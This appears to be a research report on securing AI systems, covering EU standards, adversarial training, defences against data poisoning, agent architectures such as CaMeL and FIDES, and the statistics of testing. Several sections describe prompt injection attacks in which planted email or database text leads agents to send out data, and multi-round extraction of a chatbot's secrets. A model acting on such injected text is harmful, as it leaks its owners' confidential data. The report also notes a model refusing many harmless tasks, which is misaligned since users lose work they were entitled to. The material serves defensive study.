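| 7. Vulnerabilities | Weaknesses specific to AI | Can faint pixel changes hide a tumour from the model? |
| 8. Threats | Attacks that could exploit those weaknesses | Could a dishonest insider make such changes? |
| 9. Risks | Which risks are relevant, and which are acceptable | How likely is this, and how many patients could it harm? |
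| 10. Measures | Ways to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks | What happens to a scan that looks altered? |
| 11. Verification and testing | When and how to test, what the attacker knows, acceptance criteria | How many altered scans may fool the model? |
| 12. Documentation | Records of all these steps, and instructions for use | Which remaining weaknesses must the hospital know about? |

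Clause 10 applies the same five kinds of measure to each of five problems: data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and model flaws. For an altered scan, prevention could mean restricting who can edit the archive, and detection could mean comparing the scan with the scanner's original. The hospital could respond by sending the scan to a radiologist, and the vendor could resolve the weakness by retraining the model. Control, which the draft defines as limiting or managing the consequences over time, could mean that a radiologist eventually reads every scan, whatever score the model gives it.

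This structure improves on Article 15, which names the attacks but gives no procedure for dealing with them. An assessor can follow a single threat through the documents and see where the provider's reasoning fails. For example, if clause 8 of a provider's file lists a dishonest insider as a threat, clause 11 should contain a test in which the attacker has an insider's knowledge.

The definitions also leave unsettled whether an authorised user can count as an attacker. CEN and CENELEC define cybersecurity as resilience against "malicious third parties", which seems to exclude users. But they also define direct prompt injection as an attack in which someone gives crafted instructions directly to the system, and users are best placed to do that. A cautious provider should test for attacks by both third parties and users.

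The draft doesn't cover conventional cybersecurity, so checking defences against some attacks will require other standards as well. EchoLeak, for instance, exploited both an AI-specific weakness and an ordinary software one. If two teams apply two standards, someone also has to check for attacks that combine both kinds of weakness.

### "Objective criteria" and no guarantee

In the scope of prEN 18282, CEN and CENELEC promise "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal. Two principles in the introduction limit this promise. Principle 3 states that techniques are not equally mature or available for every type of system. If a technique is "not reasonably attainable", the provider may use another one and justify the choice in its technical documentation. Principle 4 rules out any guarantee "against all possible attacks" and describes the aim as reducing risk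 in a proportionate, evidence-based way, in line with the state of the art.

Principle 4 fits the Act, which does not require complete protection either. But it makes a presumption of conformity a weaker assurance than the name may suggest. Authorities will presume that a vendor that follows the standard has done enough to comply with the law, but an attacker may still succeed.

Principle 3 is harder to reconcile with the promise. The two are compatible if the criteria concern results. For example, a criterion could require that an attacker with 1,000 queries cannot hide more than a certain share of tumours, and leave the method to the provider. Any alternative method would then have to pass the same test. But if the criteria only concern whether the provider has considered, implemented and documented suitable measures, a provider that uses an alternative decides for itself whether its justification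 is good enough. This matters most for systems such as hiring software, where no outside body reads the justification before sale.

The acceptance criteria in clause 11.9 therefore deserve particular attention. The clause is short, sharing a page with two other clauses on testing and the start of the clause on documentation. It could still contain a strict rule, such as a requirement to set a threshold before testing and justify it by the harm at stake. The Commission will have to decide whether the final wording meets its own demand for objectively verifiable tests.

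### Why lawmakers postponed the duties

The standards are late. According to Tamponi and colleagues, the original deadline of 30 April 2025 later slipped to early 2026. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC set a new target of the last quarter of 2026 and adopted exceptional measures to meet it. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the responses to a draft's public enquiry were positive, CEN and CENELEC could skip the final formal vote and leave any comments for the next version. This saves time, but a weakness that a commenter finds could remain in the first version, which providers will use when the duties begin.

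Lawmakers then postponed the duties. The European Union said this was mainly because standards and guidance were not ready and many countries had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment procedures. Without these, providers would have faced higher costs than keeping the original date justified. The duties for listed uses such as hiring now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

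These dates will apply even if the standards are late again, in which case providers will have to comply without them. In February 2026 the Commission was not planning to write its own "common specifications", which the AI Act allows as a substitute for the standards, though it said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. The law firm White & Case notes in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the extra time does not materially reduce the work companies have to do.

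The delay also enlarges a gap in the Act's coverage. A vendor that sells the first unit of a chest-scan classifier before August 2028 can keep selling that model after that date without meeting Article 15, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The exemption spares vendors from recertifying old products, but it also discourages redesign, because a vendor that could make its classifier much more robust that way would have to weigh the improvement against the cost of a full assessment. Existing medical-device law still applies.

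### Are the standards too general?

The Commission's research centre has recommended a few "horizontal" standards, which apply to AI in every sector, with sector-specific rules only where strictly necessary. It also wants these standards to be clear and prescriptive enough for particular uses. Tamponi and colleagues doubt that a standard can be both horizontal and that prescriptive. They point out that the Commission, in its own request to CEN and CENELEC, allows for specifications by sector and asks for at least a range of technical options, with guidance on choosing among them.

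They compare two studies of medical image classifiers to show why context matters. One classifier detected kidney cancer in tissue images, and researchers tested it against six kinds of adversarial attack at three strengths. The other looked for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Its developers trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen, China, and also tested it on American images to see whether it still worked for a different population. Both studies used the same measure of how well a classifier separates diseased from healthy cases, before and after the disturbance (the attacks in one study, the change of population in the other). A good result in one study would be little evidence of robustness to the disturbance in the other.

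The comparison supports the case for more detailed standards, but it shows only what two groups of researchers chose to test, which may differ from what a hospital needs. A chest X-ray classifier can face both a new patient population and a dishonest insider. If a sector standard required only tests on new populations because those are the tests in the chest X-ray literature, it would be detailed but still omit attacks.

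Tamponi and colleagues propose keeping horizontal standards for common principles and vocabulary, and adding standards for each sector that list the relevant disturbances, their causes and possible countermeasures. A repository run by the standards organisations would link these to current tests, benchmarks and sandboxes (supervised settings for trying out new systems). Providers could report their experiences and propose new methods, so the repository could change faster than a standard.

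This could solve a problem with attacks, since a new one may appear within weeks. But the repository would only inform providers, because the presumption of conformity comes from standards that the Commission has cited. A provider that followed an outdated standard would keep its presumption, while one that used a better method from the repository would have to justify that method. Somebody would also have to vet the proposals, since companies have an interest in recommending tests that their own products pass. The repository would work better if standards required providers to consult it and explain why they had left out any relevant test.

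### Who writes the standards?

A cited standard has legal effects, so it matters who writes it and whether outsiders can follow the work. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, complained that large technology companies dominate the work and that the public cannot see which experts represent whom. JTC 21's rules forbid participants from revealing each other's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes.

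The European Commission replied that standards need industry's technical expertise and that companies are their main users. It cited a survey in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. These figures weaken the claim that industry has a majority, but they do not show who wrote which clause or whom the independent consultants work for. The complainants had asked for consultants to disclose their clients.

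The law on access to the documents is only partly settled. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing finished harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The European Ombudsman's letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, noted that the court did not decide whether the same holds for agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The Commission believes that these are not part of the law and that disclosing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to seek more transparency from the organisations that develop the standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

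For resistance to attack, the committee's minutes could matter as much as the final text. Suppose a draft limited how often an attack may succeed, and the committee removed the limit. Hospitals would want to know whether the experts found that nobody could measure the rate reliably or whether vendors objected that their products would fail. Security is a reason to keep the details of particular unrepaired weaknesses secret, but not the names of the people who decide what counts as acceptable.

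### Three other routes

ETSI's voluntary standard for AI security, EN 304 223, has a companion specification for assessing conformance, TS 104 216. Such an assessment can give a customer more evidence than the supplier's own claims, and it can cover an email assistant that falls outside the AI Act's high-risk rules. But EN 304 223 sets no pass mark for security tests, so an assessor who finds that a company tested its assistant against prompt injection still has to judge whether the rate at which attacks still succeed is acceptable.

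In the United States, NIST proposed "control overlays" for AI in August 2025. They build on its large catalogue of security controls, such as restricting access and keeping logs, which many organisations already use. Each overlay selects and adapts the controls that suit a particular situation. The proposal had separate overlays for generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. This comes closer to the context-sensitive guidance that Tamponi and colleagues want, though it divides systems by technology and role, not by sector. The overlays are voluntary for companies, and having a control in place does not show that it stops an attack.

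China has gone further than other countries in setting numerical thresholds. Its *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical document of February 2024, applies to services that generate content for the public. A provider must compile at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, which range from discrimination to content that the state bans on political grounds. It then draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90% of the service's answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer, and at most 5% of a sample that it should answer. When people inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, at least 96% must be acceptable. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025.

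### What a pass mark gains and what it invites

With a pass mark, a provider knows when it has done enough, and an authority can reject a service without first arguing about what "appropriate" means. Customers can compare products if the tests are the same. The Chinese refusal tests also show why two marks can be useful, since a service that refused every question would get a perfect score on the first test but fail the second. A standard for chest-scan classifiers would need a similar pair, because a classifier that flags every scan never misses a tumour, even under attack, but is useless for deciding which scans a radiologist should read first.

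Under the Chinese scheme, providers compile the questions themselves. A provider can choose easy ones, or train its model on the questions until it passes, without making the model safer when users ask something else. A provider also has little reason to improve a service that already scores 90%. An independent assessor could reduce these problems by writing the questions, keeping them secret and replacing them regularly, but this would cost money and the assessor would have to keep up with new attacks.

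A share of correct answers is also a poor measure of resistance to attack. A service that gives unacceptable answers to 100 of 1,000 questions passes the Chinese test, but an attacker can search for those 100 questions and reuse them. For the email assistant, even one reliable way of extracting confidential files may be too many. A more useful pass mark for attacks would include a threat model as well as a tolerated success rate. For example, a tester who knows the assistant's filters might have two weeks to steal a planted document, and the assistant would fail if the tester succeeded once. Providers would then know what they had to withstand, and customers would know that a pass did not cover an attacker who had three months.

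## How are AI systems built to withstand attack?

A developer can make a model harder to fool, or design the surrounding system so that an attacker gains little by fooling it. The main way to harden an image classifier is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model throughout training and corrects the resulting mistakes.

### Adversarial training

In ordinary training, a developer adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its average loss, a number that grows as the model's answers get worse. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed reducing the loss under the worst allowed attack instead:

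min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image such as a scan, y is its correct label, θ stands for the parameters, δ is a change to the pixels, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. L is the loss, and E is the average over images and their labels. The maximum describes an attacker who picks the most damaging change for each image. The minimum describes a developer who picks the parameters that minimize this damage on average. S represents the threat model and often allows every pixel to change by up to 8/255 of the brightness range, or about 3%.

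Finding the exact maximum for a large network is impractical, so developers search for a change that is nearly as bad. In one training step for the chest-scan classifier, the developer would take a batch of labelled scans and add a little random noise to each. Software would then calculate whether brightening or darkening each pixel raises the loss, and shift the pixel by 2/255 in that direction. If the shift took a pixel more than 8/255 from its original value, the software would move it back to that limit. After ten rounds, the software would calculate the loss on the altered scans, still using the correct labels, and adjust the model's parameters slightly to reduce that loss. The next batch would need a new attack because the model would have changed.

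Mądry and colleagues note that if the loss is small for every allowed change, no allowed attack can succeed. But a search for the worst change may miss it. To see how likely this was, they restarted their search from 100,000 random points for each of a few images, and it always ended at a similar loss. They conjectured that other attacks based on the same kind of calculation would not do much better. This has held up fairly well for their own model, which classified 46% of small photographs correctly under their strongest attack. RobustBench, a public ranking that uses a newer set of attacks, lists it at 44%. This evidence is still experimental, and a proof would require a different kind of training, aimed at certificates.

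### What hardening costs

The search greatly increases the computation needed for training. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a training step with a ten-round attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Their best model needed 300 million artificial images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to learn to sort tiny pictures into ten classes such as "cat" and "truck".

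That model leads the RobustBench ranking for CIFAR-10, the standard collection of such pictures. It classifies 93.68% of ordinary images correctly and 73.71% of attacked ones, when the attacker may change each pixel by up to 8/255. A model with ordinary training gets 94.78% of ordinary images right and 0.0% of attacked ones. On a similar collection with 100 classes, RobustBench's top model gets 75.22% of ordinary images right and 42.66% of attacked ones.

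The hardened CIFAR-10 model is only about one percentage point less accurate on ordinary images, but it is also a much larger network and was trained on the extra images, which may hide some of the accuracy lost to hardening. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 hardened models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. The hardened models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 points less accurate on ordinary images, depending on the image collection and the type of attack. Among pairs with exactly the same design, the range was 4 to 14 points.

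Whether a hospital should accept this loss of accuracy depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose that hardening lowers the share of tumours found on ordinary scans from 95% to 91%, but raises the share found on attacked scans from zero to 70%. The hardened classifier then finds more tumours overall only if attackers alter more than about 5% of the scans that show one. Few hospitals would expect attacks to be nearly that common. A hospital worried about a single dishonest employee would do better to control who can edit the archive, which doesn't reduce accuracy.

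More computing power will not remove the trade-off soon. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robustness on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, and that reaching that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, 100,000 times the threshold at which the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. In a small experiment, they found that people also classify no more than about 90% of the attacked images correctly, because some changes make a picture look like something else. Part of the remaining gap therefore comes from a flaw in how researchers define the allowed changes.

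Adversarial training also prepares a model only for the kinds of changes included in its training. A classifier that withstands faint pixel changes may still fail when someone crops the image or covers part of it. For text, it is hard to define which changes to include, since the sender of an email can write anything. Developers instead train language models to prioritize the owner's instructions over instructions that appear in documents.

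### Defences against poisoning

Adversarial training relies on correct labels, which an attacker can tamper with by poisoning the training data. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, expect poisoning to become more likely as AI systems become more valuable targets. As in food safety, the defences are to know where the data comes from, inspect it, and be able to recall a batch.

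A vendor that trains its classifier on scans from 21 hospitals can record who supplied each scan, who labelled it and which software processed it. It can also store a hash of each scan's file, a short fingerprint calculated from the contents that will no longer match if anyone alters them. These records do not stop a hospital from supplying bad scans, but if a hospital later reports a break-in, the vendor knows which scans to withdraw.

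A vendor that uses a ready-made component, such as a pre-trained model, can check the publisher's digital signature. A valid signature shows that the file was signed with the publisher's key and has not changed since. The model could still contain a backdoor, because the publisher may have unknowingly trained it on poisoned data before signing it.

Screening means looking for suspicious examples before training. Software can flag near-duplicates, scans that look unlike others with the same label, and labels that a second radiologist disputes. This catches careless attackers, but a careful one makes each poisoned scan look ordinary, so the pattern shows only across many scans. The vendor can look for such patterns by retraining the model without one hospital's data at a time and checking for unexpected changes in its behaviour, though this takes 21 more training runs.

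Another option limits the damage from poisoned data without having to find it. The vendor trains a separate small model on each hospital's scans and lets the 21 models vote, so an attacker who controls one hospital's data controls only one vote. If 13 models vote "tumour" and eight vote "no tumour", the attacker can at most change the count to 12 to nine, and the majority still votes "tumour". However, each model learns from far fewer scans and is probably less accurate.

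Once the vendor discovers poisoning, it has to remove the bad data and retrain. Backdoors can survive further training, so it should start from a version that predates the attack, which it can do only if it saved one. If the company behind the email assistant rents its language model from another developer, it cannot retrain the model and can only switch to another version or limit what the model can do.

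### Fewer permissions and more checks

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a 2026 position paper, proposes treating the model as an untrusted component and enforcing security rules outside it, much as an operating system restricts the programs it runs.

The oldest such rule is least privilege, the principle behind ETSI's requirement that a system have only the permissions it needs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains why this rule is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary software. The developer of a phone app knows its purpose and can list the permissions it needs. A language model can do many things, and the permissions it needs depend on what a user with no security training has just asked it to do. In practice, agents often have access to all their tools all the time. Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry and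 government to rank priorities for AI security, and better permission frameworks for agents came third in importance. Some of the authors work for companies that could profit from the recommendations.

Restricting permissions is not enough when the task requires dangerous ones. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a user who asks an assistant to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. The assistant must be able to read and send email, which is all an attacker needs. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if a system is allowed to send email, injected text can still get data out in a plausible-looking message.

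The system therefore also has to check each action before it takes effect. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, call this "complete mediation" and count it among the design principles that have guided computer security for five decades. The system could ask the owner to approve every message, but people who see many such requests soon approve them without reading.

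Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, a system that makes the check in ordinary code. It labels every piece of data by whether its source is trusted and who may read it. Once text from an outside email reaches the model, FIDES treats everything the model proposes as untrusted, and the code can refuse to send mail to an external address. This works even if the attacker has completely deceived the model. With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions. With the rules switched off, every design they tested, including FIDES, let realistic attacks through.

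### CaMeL: separating instructions from data

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, goes further by keeping untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. It builds on an idea Simon Willison proposed in 2023. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's parts, which the table lists under simplified names.

| Part | What it receives | What it does |
|---|---|---|
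| Planning model | The owner's request and descriptions of the tools | Writes a short program that carries out the request |
| Reading model | Untrusted text, such as emails | Extracts or summarises information, with no access to tools |
| Interpreter (ordinary code) | The program | Runs it, calls the tools, and records where each value came from and who may read it |
| Policies (ordinary code) | Each proposed tool call, with those records | Allow or refuse the call |

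Suppose the owner asks the assistant to find Bob's address in recent messages and send him the text "Meeting at 3pm". The planning model writes a program with three steps: fetch the messages, have the reading model extract Bob's address, and send the text to that address. The planning model never sees the messages, because it finishes the program before the interpreter fetches them. The interpreter marks the messages as untrusted, and the address that the reading model returns is also marked as untrusted because it came from them. A policy checks the recipient before the text is sent.

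If one of the messages contains an instruction to forward confidential files, it may influence the reading model, but that model has no tools, and the program has no step that forwards files. The attacker can still try to make the reading model return a false address for Bob. A policy that accepts only recipients from trusted sources would block the false address, but it would also block the legitimate request, since Bob's real address comes from the same untrusted messages.

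Such refusals are one reason these systems fail to complete some legitimate tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL, with its policies and a small language model, on the 97 AgentDojo tasks without any attacks, and it completed 49. Their extension, CaMeLoT, completed 51. Both systems blocked the same 17 tasks, and in another 22 the small model's plan did not do what the user wanted under either system.

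CaMeLoT checks the whole program before running any of it. CaMeL's policies check one tool call at a time, so they are ill suited to rules about the order of steps, such as "the owner must approve a message before it leaves the company". CaMeLoT translates the program into a diagram of all the paths it could take, and a standard verification tool searches for a path that breaks a rule. In a simulated security office, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans the researchers wrote, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. The researchers designed most of the seven so that CaMeL could not catch them, so the result illustrates the difference between the systems but does not measure how often it matters.

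#### Several agents working together

Large assistants often divide their work among several agents, and Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found that protecting each agent with CaMeL is not enough. They asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. A database agent fetched the records, one of which contained an attacker's instruction. The instruction never reached the coordinator's planning model, but the coordinator's program pasted the summary into its request to a third agent, which sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as a trusted instruction and also emailed the applicants' data to the attacker.

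Multi-CaMeL gives agents two separate channels for messages to each other, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The receiving agent's planning model receives only the instruction, and the agent's program uses the data without passing them to that model.

The design guarantees that the agents take only steps allowed by a plan based on the owner's request and other trusted information. An attacker's text cannot add a step, but it can influence which planned branch the program follows and change the data that pass through. Policies would have to catch harmful data, and the experiments ran without any such policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues also warn that the interpreter, which they took from CaMeL, can miss some indirect dependencies on untrusted data. The current software may therefore not always enforce the design's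 guarantee.

One study tested five language models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. For each combination of model and set-up, it ran 949 attacks and, separately, 97 tasks without attacks.

| Language model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | Tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
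| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

No attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL with any model. With CaMeL on each agent, attacks still succeeded 0.5% of the time on GPT-4.1 and 0.4% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Fable 5's figures are low partly because it refused many harmless tasks. Of the 45 it did not refuse, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version.

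Most of the lost tasks fail because the planning model must write its program before the data are read, so it cannot add a step when an email turns out to require one. CaMeL therefore prevents the assistant from carrying out an instruction such as "do whatever the boss asks in this morning's email". In the tests reported in *ToolFence* (2026), CaMeL was also significantly slower than simpler defences that filter text or add warnings to the prompt.

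### Redundancy and safe shutdown

Some attacks will get through, so a system also needs a way to limit the harm. One way is redundancy, which means having a second component that can catch or replace a failing one. Redundancy works against chance faults because two components seldom break at once, but an attacker can make them fail together, since an adversarial example that fools one model often fools another. A useful backup therefore has to fail in different ways from the component it backs up. For example, if a radiologist eventually reads every scan, whatever score the model gives it, a successful attack delays the diagnosis but doesn't prevent it.

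Safe shutdown requires deciding in advance what happens when the system stops. If the hospital switches off the classifier, the software can list scans in order of arrival, as it did before the hospital bought the classifier. It makes sense to shut down the email assistant in stages. The company can withdraw the assistant's permission to send email but let it keep reading, so that employees can still use its summaries. The company can also hold outgoing messages for ten minutes to give an alarm time to stop them.

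The off switch has to work whatever the model does, for instance by cancelling the password or key the assistant uses to reach the mail server. The switch also creates a new target, because an attacker who learns what triggers the alarm can set it off on purpose and keep the assistant out of use. The fallback must therefore be good enough to use for days.

### Nine defences and a persistent attacker

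*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026) compared defences inside the model's instructions with defences in ordinary code. The test chatbot had three secrets, such as a login token, in the hidden instructions that a developer writes for a model. A second AI system tried to extract them through ordinary conversation. It sent ten messages per round, kept the most successful, and rewrote them for the next round. The main experiments used Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters turned off, and the attacker made more than 20,000 attempts against nine configurations.

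A configuration with no defence leaked its full instructions almost at once. Four others relied on the model to protect itself, for example by telling it never to reveal credentials or by marking the user's text as data only. A 25-round test would have made these four look much safer than they were, because they had leaked only a little by then. With up to 500 rounds allowed, all four leaked almost everything, the weakest in round 49 and the strongest in round 277.

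Another configuration screened incoming messages, partly with fixed rules in code and partly with a second language model. It was defeated in round 39, sooner than any of the four that relied on the model itself. The success of a defence therefore did not come from being written in code. A list of forbidden phrases cannot cover the endless ways to ask for a secret.

The defence that held was a filter in application code that checked the chatbot's answers and blocked any that contained a piece of the hidden instructions. Alone or combined with all the other defences, it leaked nothing in 15,000 attempts. (Deep and colleagues give this total but also describe six runs of 5,000 attempts each, which would make 30,000.)

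This result is narrow because both the filter and the program that scored the leaks looked for exact matches. If the chatbot had revealed a secret in encoded form or spelled it out letter by letter, the filter could have let it through and the scoring would have missed it. The zero shows that the filter reliably blocked the strings it was looking for, but the attacker may still have learned something. Deep and colleagues partly acknowledge this by listing such disguised leaks as a problem for future work. Most of them also work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing, and the paper recommends the company's product.

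Several weak defences were much stronger together than any one of them alone. Without the output filter, the combined defences leaked something in 23 of 5,000 attempts, but the leaks were minor. The worst scored 0.10 on a scale where a single secret counts for 0.30. No complete secret came out verbatim, only fragments such as the chatbot's name or a phrase from its instructions.

A filter of this kind would give the email assistant little protection. The chatbot's developer could list its three secrets, but the assistant's secrets are whatever is confidential in thousands of emails, and a summary expresses them in new words. A simpler way to protect passwords and keys, which Deep and colleagues also recommend, is to keep them out of the model's instructions and let ordinary software use them on the model's behalf.

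### Does system design beat model training?

These results support a version of the claim that security belongs in the system rather than the model. FIDES stopped attacks only with its rules switched on, and multi-CaMeL reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-4.1 from 36.1% to zero. A rule in code also applies to attacks nobody has thought of yet, as long as they end in the action it forbids.

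In the same table, however, the newest models resisted attacks well without any version of CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks, and Claude Fable 5 resisted all but 1.5%. Better training is a likely reason, though a low rate of successful attacks can have other causes. Only 2.1% of the attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, perhaps because it fails at most tasks, including the attacker's. For GPT-5.5, multi-CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by about 20 percentage points and prevented no attack that the benchmark could detect.

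That does not make GPT-5.5 safe without it. The benchmark's attacks are not tailored to each model, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which participants who adapted their attacks had some success against every leading model they tried. A company whose assistant handles trade secrets may reasonably accept a 20-point loss in exchange for a rule that does not depend on the attacker's skill, while a well-trained model and a spending limit may be enough for someone who uses an assistant to plan holidays.

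System design has the clearest advantage when a developer can define the harmful action in code, such as "sends mail to an address the owner did not supply". It helps much less when the harm lies in the content of an answer. Suppose the owner asks the assistant which of three suppliers made the best offer, and one supplier has hidden instructions in its email. CaMeL's reading model may then return a slanted comparison. No message leaves the company, the program runs as planned and every policy is satisfied, but the owner signs the wrong contract. The benchmarks here count harmful actions and leaked strings, so they don't measure how well training protects against slanted answers.

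Developers can sometimes have code handle part of such a judgement. For example, the reading model can extract each supplier's price and delivery date in a fixed format, and the program can compare the numbers instead of relying on the model's opinion. This gives an attacker fewer ways to influence the result. It works for prices, but not for a question such as whether a job applicant's experience fits the post.

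The chest-scan classifier is an even clearer case, because "no tumour" is a normal answer and no rule in code can detect when it is wrong. Code can, however, check whether the scan is genuine. If the scanner signs each image as it is made, the hospital's software can reject any image altered afterwards, and the insider's attack fails however easy the model is to fool. If the interference happens before the scanner signs the image, only the model and the radiologist can still catch the mistake.

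## What can testing show, and what can it not?

No attack in the tests got past multi-CaMeL, and Deep and colleagues' output filter leaked nothing in 15,000 attempts. The strength of this evidence depends on how many attacks the testers tried and how they chose them.

### A run without failures

Suppose that a system fails each test with probability p, and that the tests are independent, so the outcome of one has no effect on another. The chance of passing all n tests is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p would make a clean run unlikely, so a clean run is evidence that p is small. To find out how small, a tester can look for the p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

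(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If a system passes n tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 95% describes the method. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, the system would pass all n tests less than 5% of the time. The probability that this particular system's failure rate is below 3/n may not be 95%, because it also depends on how good such systems usually are.

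For 15,000 independent attempts, the bound is 0.02%, or one in 5,000. But the attempts on the output filter were not independent, because the attacking program kept its best messages and rewrote them for the next round. Treating each run of 5,000 attempts as one test is safer, and 15,000 attempts make only three runs. The approximation is poor for such a small n, but by the exact formula, three runs without a successful attack are compatible with an attacker who gets through in up to 63% of runs. If there were six runs, as Deep and colleagues' description of the experiment suggests, the limit is 39%.

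Testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates. Aircraft regulators want failures that would destroy a plane to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. To support a rate of one in a billion, a vendor would need three billion tests without a failure. A hospital that takes 100,000 scans a year would need 30,000 years to supply that many. A program that classifies 1,000 scans a second could process them in 35 days, but nobody has three billion real scans with correct labels.

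When estimating a miss rate, n is the number of positive cases tested. If a classifier screens 1,000 patients and finds all ten tumours among them, n is ten, and the true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. To get that bound below 1%, the vendor would need about 300 tumours, which at the same frequency means 30,000 patients.

One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. After repairing a fault, the vendor has to start the count again with new tests, even if the repaired model passes the old ones. The repaired model is a new version, and the vendor made the repair with the old tests in view, so they are no longer a fair sample of what the model will face.

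### Random tests and attackers who search

The rule of three assumes that each kind of case turns up as often in testing as it will in practice. If a classifier handles 3,000 scans from one hospital without a mistake, its error rate is probably below 0.1% for that hospital's patients and scanners. This estimate becomes less reliable if the hospital starts using a new X-ray machine, and it no longer applies under attack, because an attacker picks inputs that are likely to cause mistakes.

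If one random input in a million triggers a flaw, 100,000 random tests have about a 90% chance of missing it (0.999999 to the power of 100,000). The tester would then correctly report a failure rate below 0.003%, since the actual rate is thirty times lower. But an attacker who can search for flaws may still find this one and use it on every scan. More random tests would help only a little. Three million would probably expose this flaw, but not one triggered by one random input in a trillion, which an attacker may find just as easily.

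The failure rate on random inputs measures how much of the input space a flaw takes up, but an attacker's success depends on whether they can reach the flaw. ETSI's *Test Methodology and Test Specification for ML-based Systems* (2025) therefore lists probabilistic testing and testing by adversarial attacks as separate methods.

Testers can search too, but the statistical bound then no longer applies. The rule of three requires a sample from a population, and nobody can sample next year's attacks. If 1,000 attacks fail, the tester learns something about attacks of the same kind by equally skilled people, but not how well an attacker with a new idea would do.

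### When the attacker can try again

A low success rate per attempt offers little protection if an attacker can easily try many times. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

| Success rate per attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 100 attempts | Within 1,000 attempts |
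|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Anthropic has published a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker, meaning one who adjusts to the defence. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes this as "meaningful risk". At that rate, an attacker who sends one email to each of 1,000 people with the same email assistant can expect about ten successes.

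Real attempts are rarely independent, though. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan, in which strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached 38% after ten and 99% after 100. A likely reason for the difference is that some situations are so easy to attack that an early attempt succeeds, while in others nearly every attempt fails, so repeating the attack adds little.

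An average attack success rate of 1% could therefore mean that attacks succeed once in 100 attempts on every mailbox, or that they succeed every time on one mailbox in 100 and never on the rest. A persistent attacker would eventually get into all the mailboxes in the first case but only 1% of them in the second. To distinguish the two cases, a tester has to report how many mailboxes were breached as well as how many attempts succeeded.

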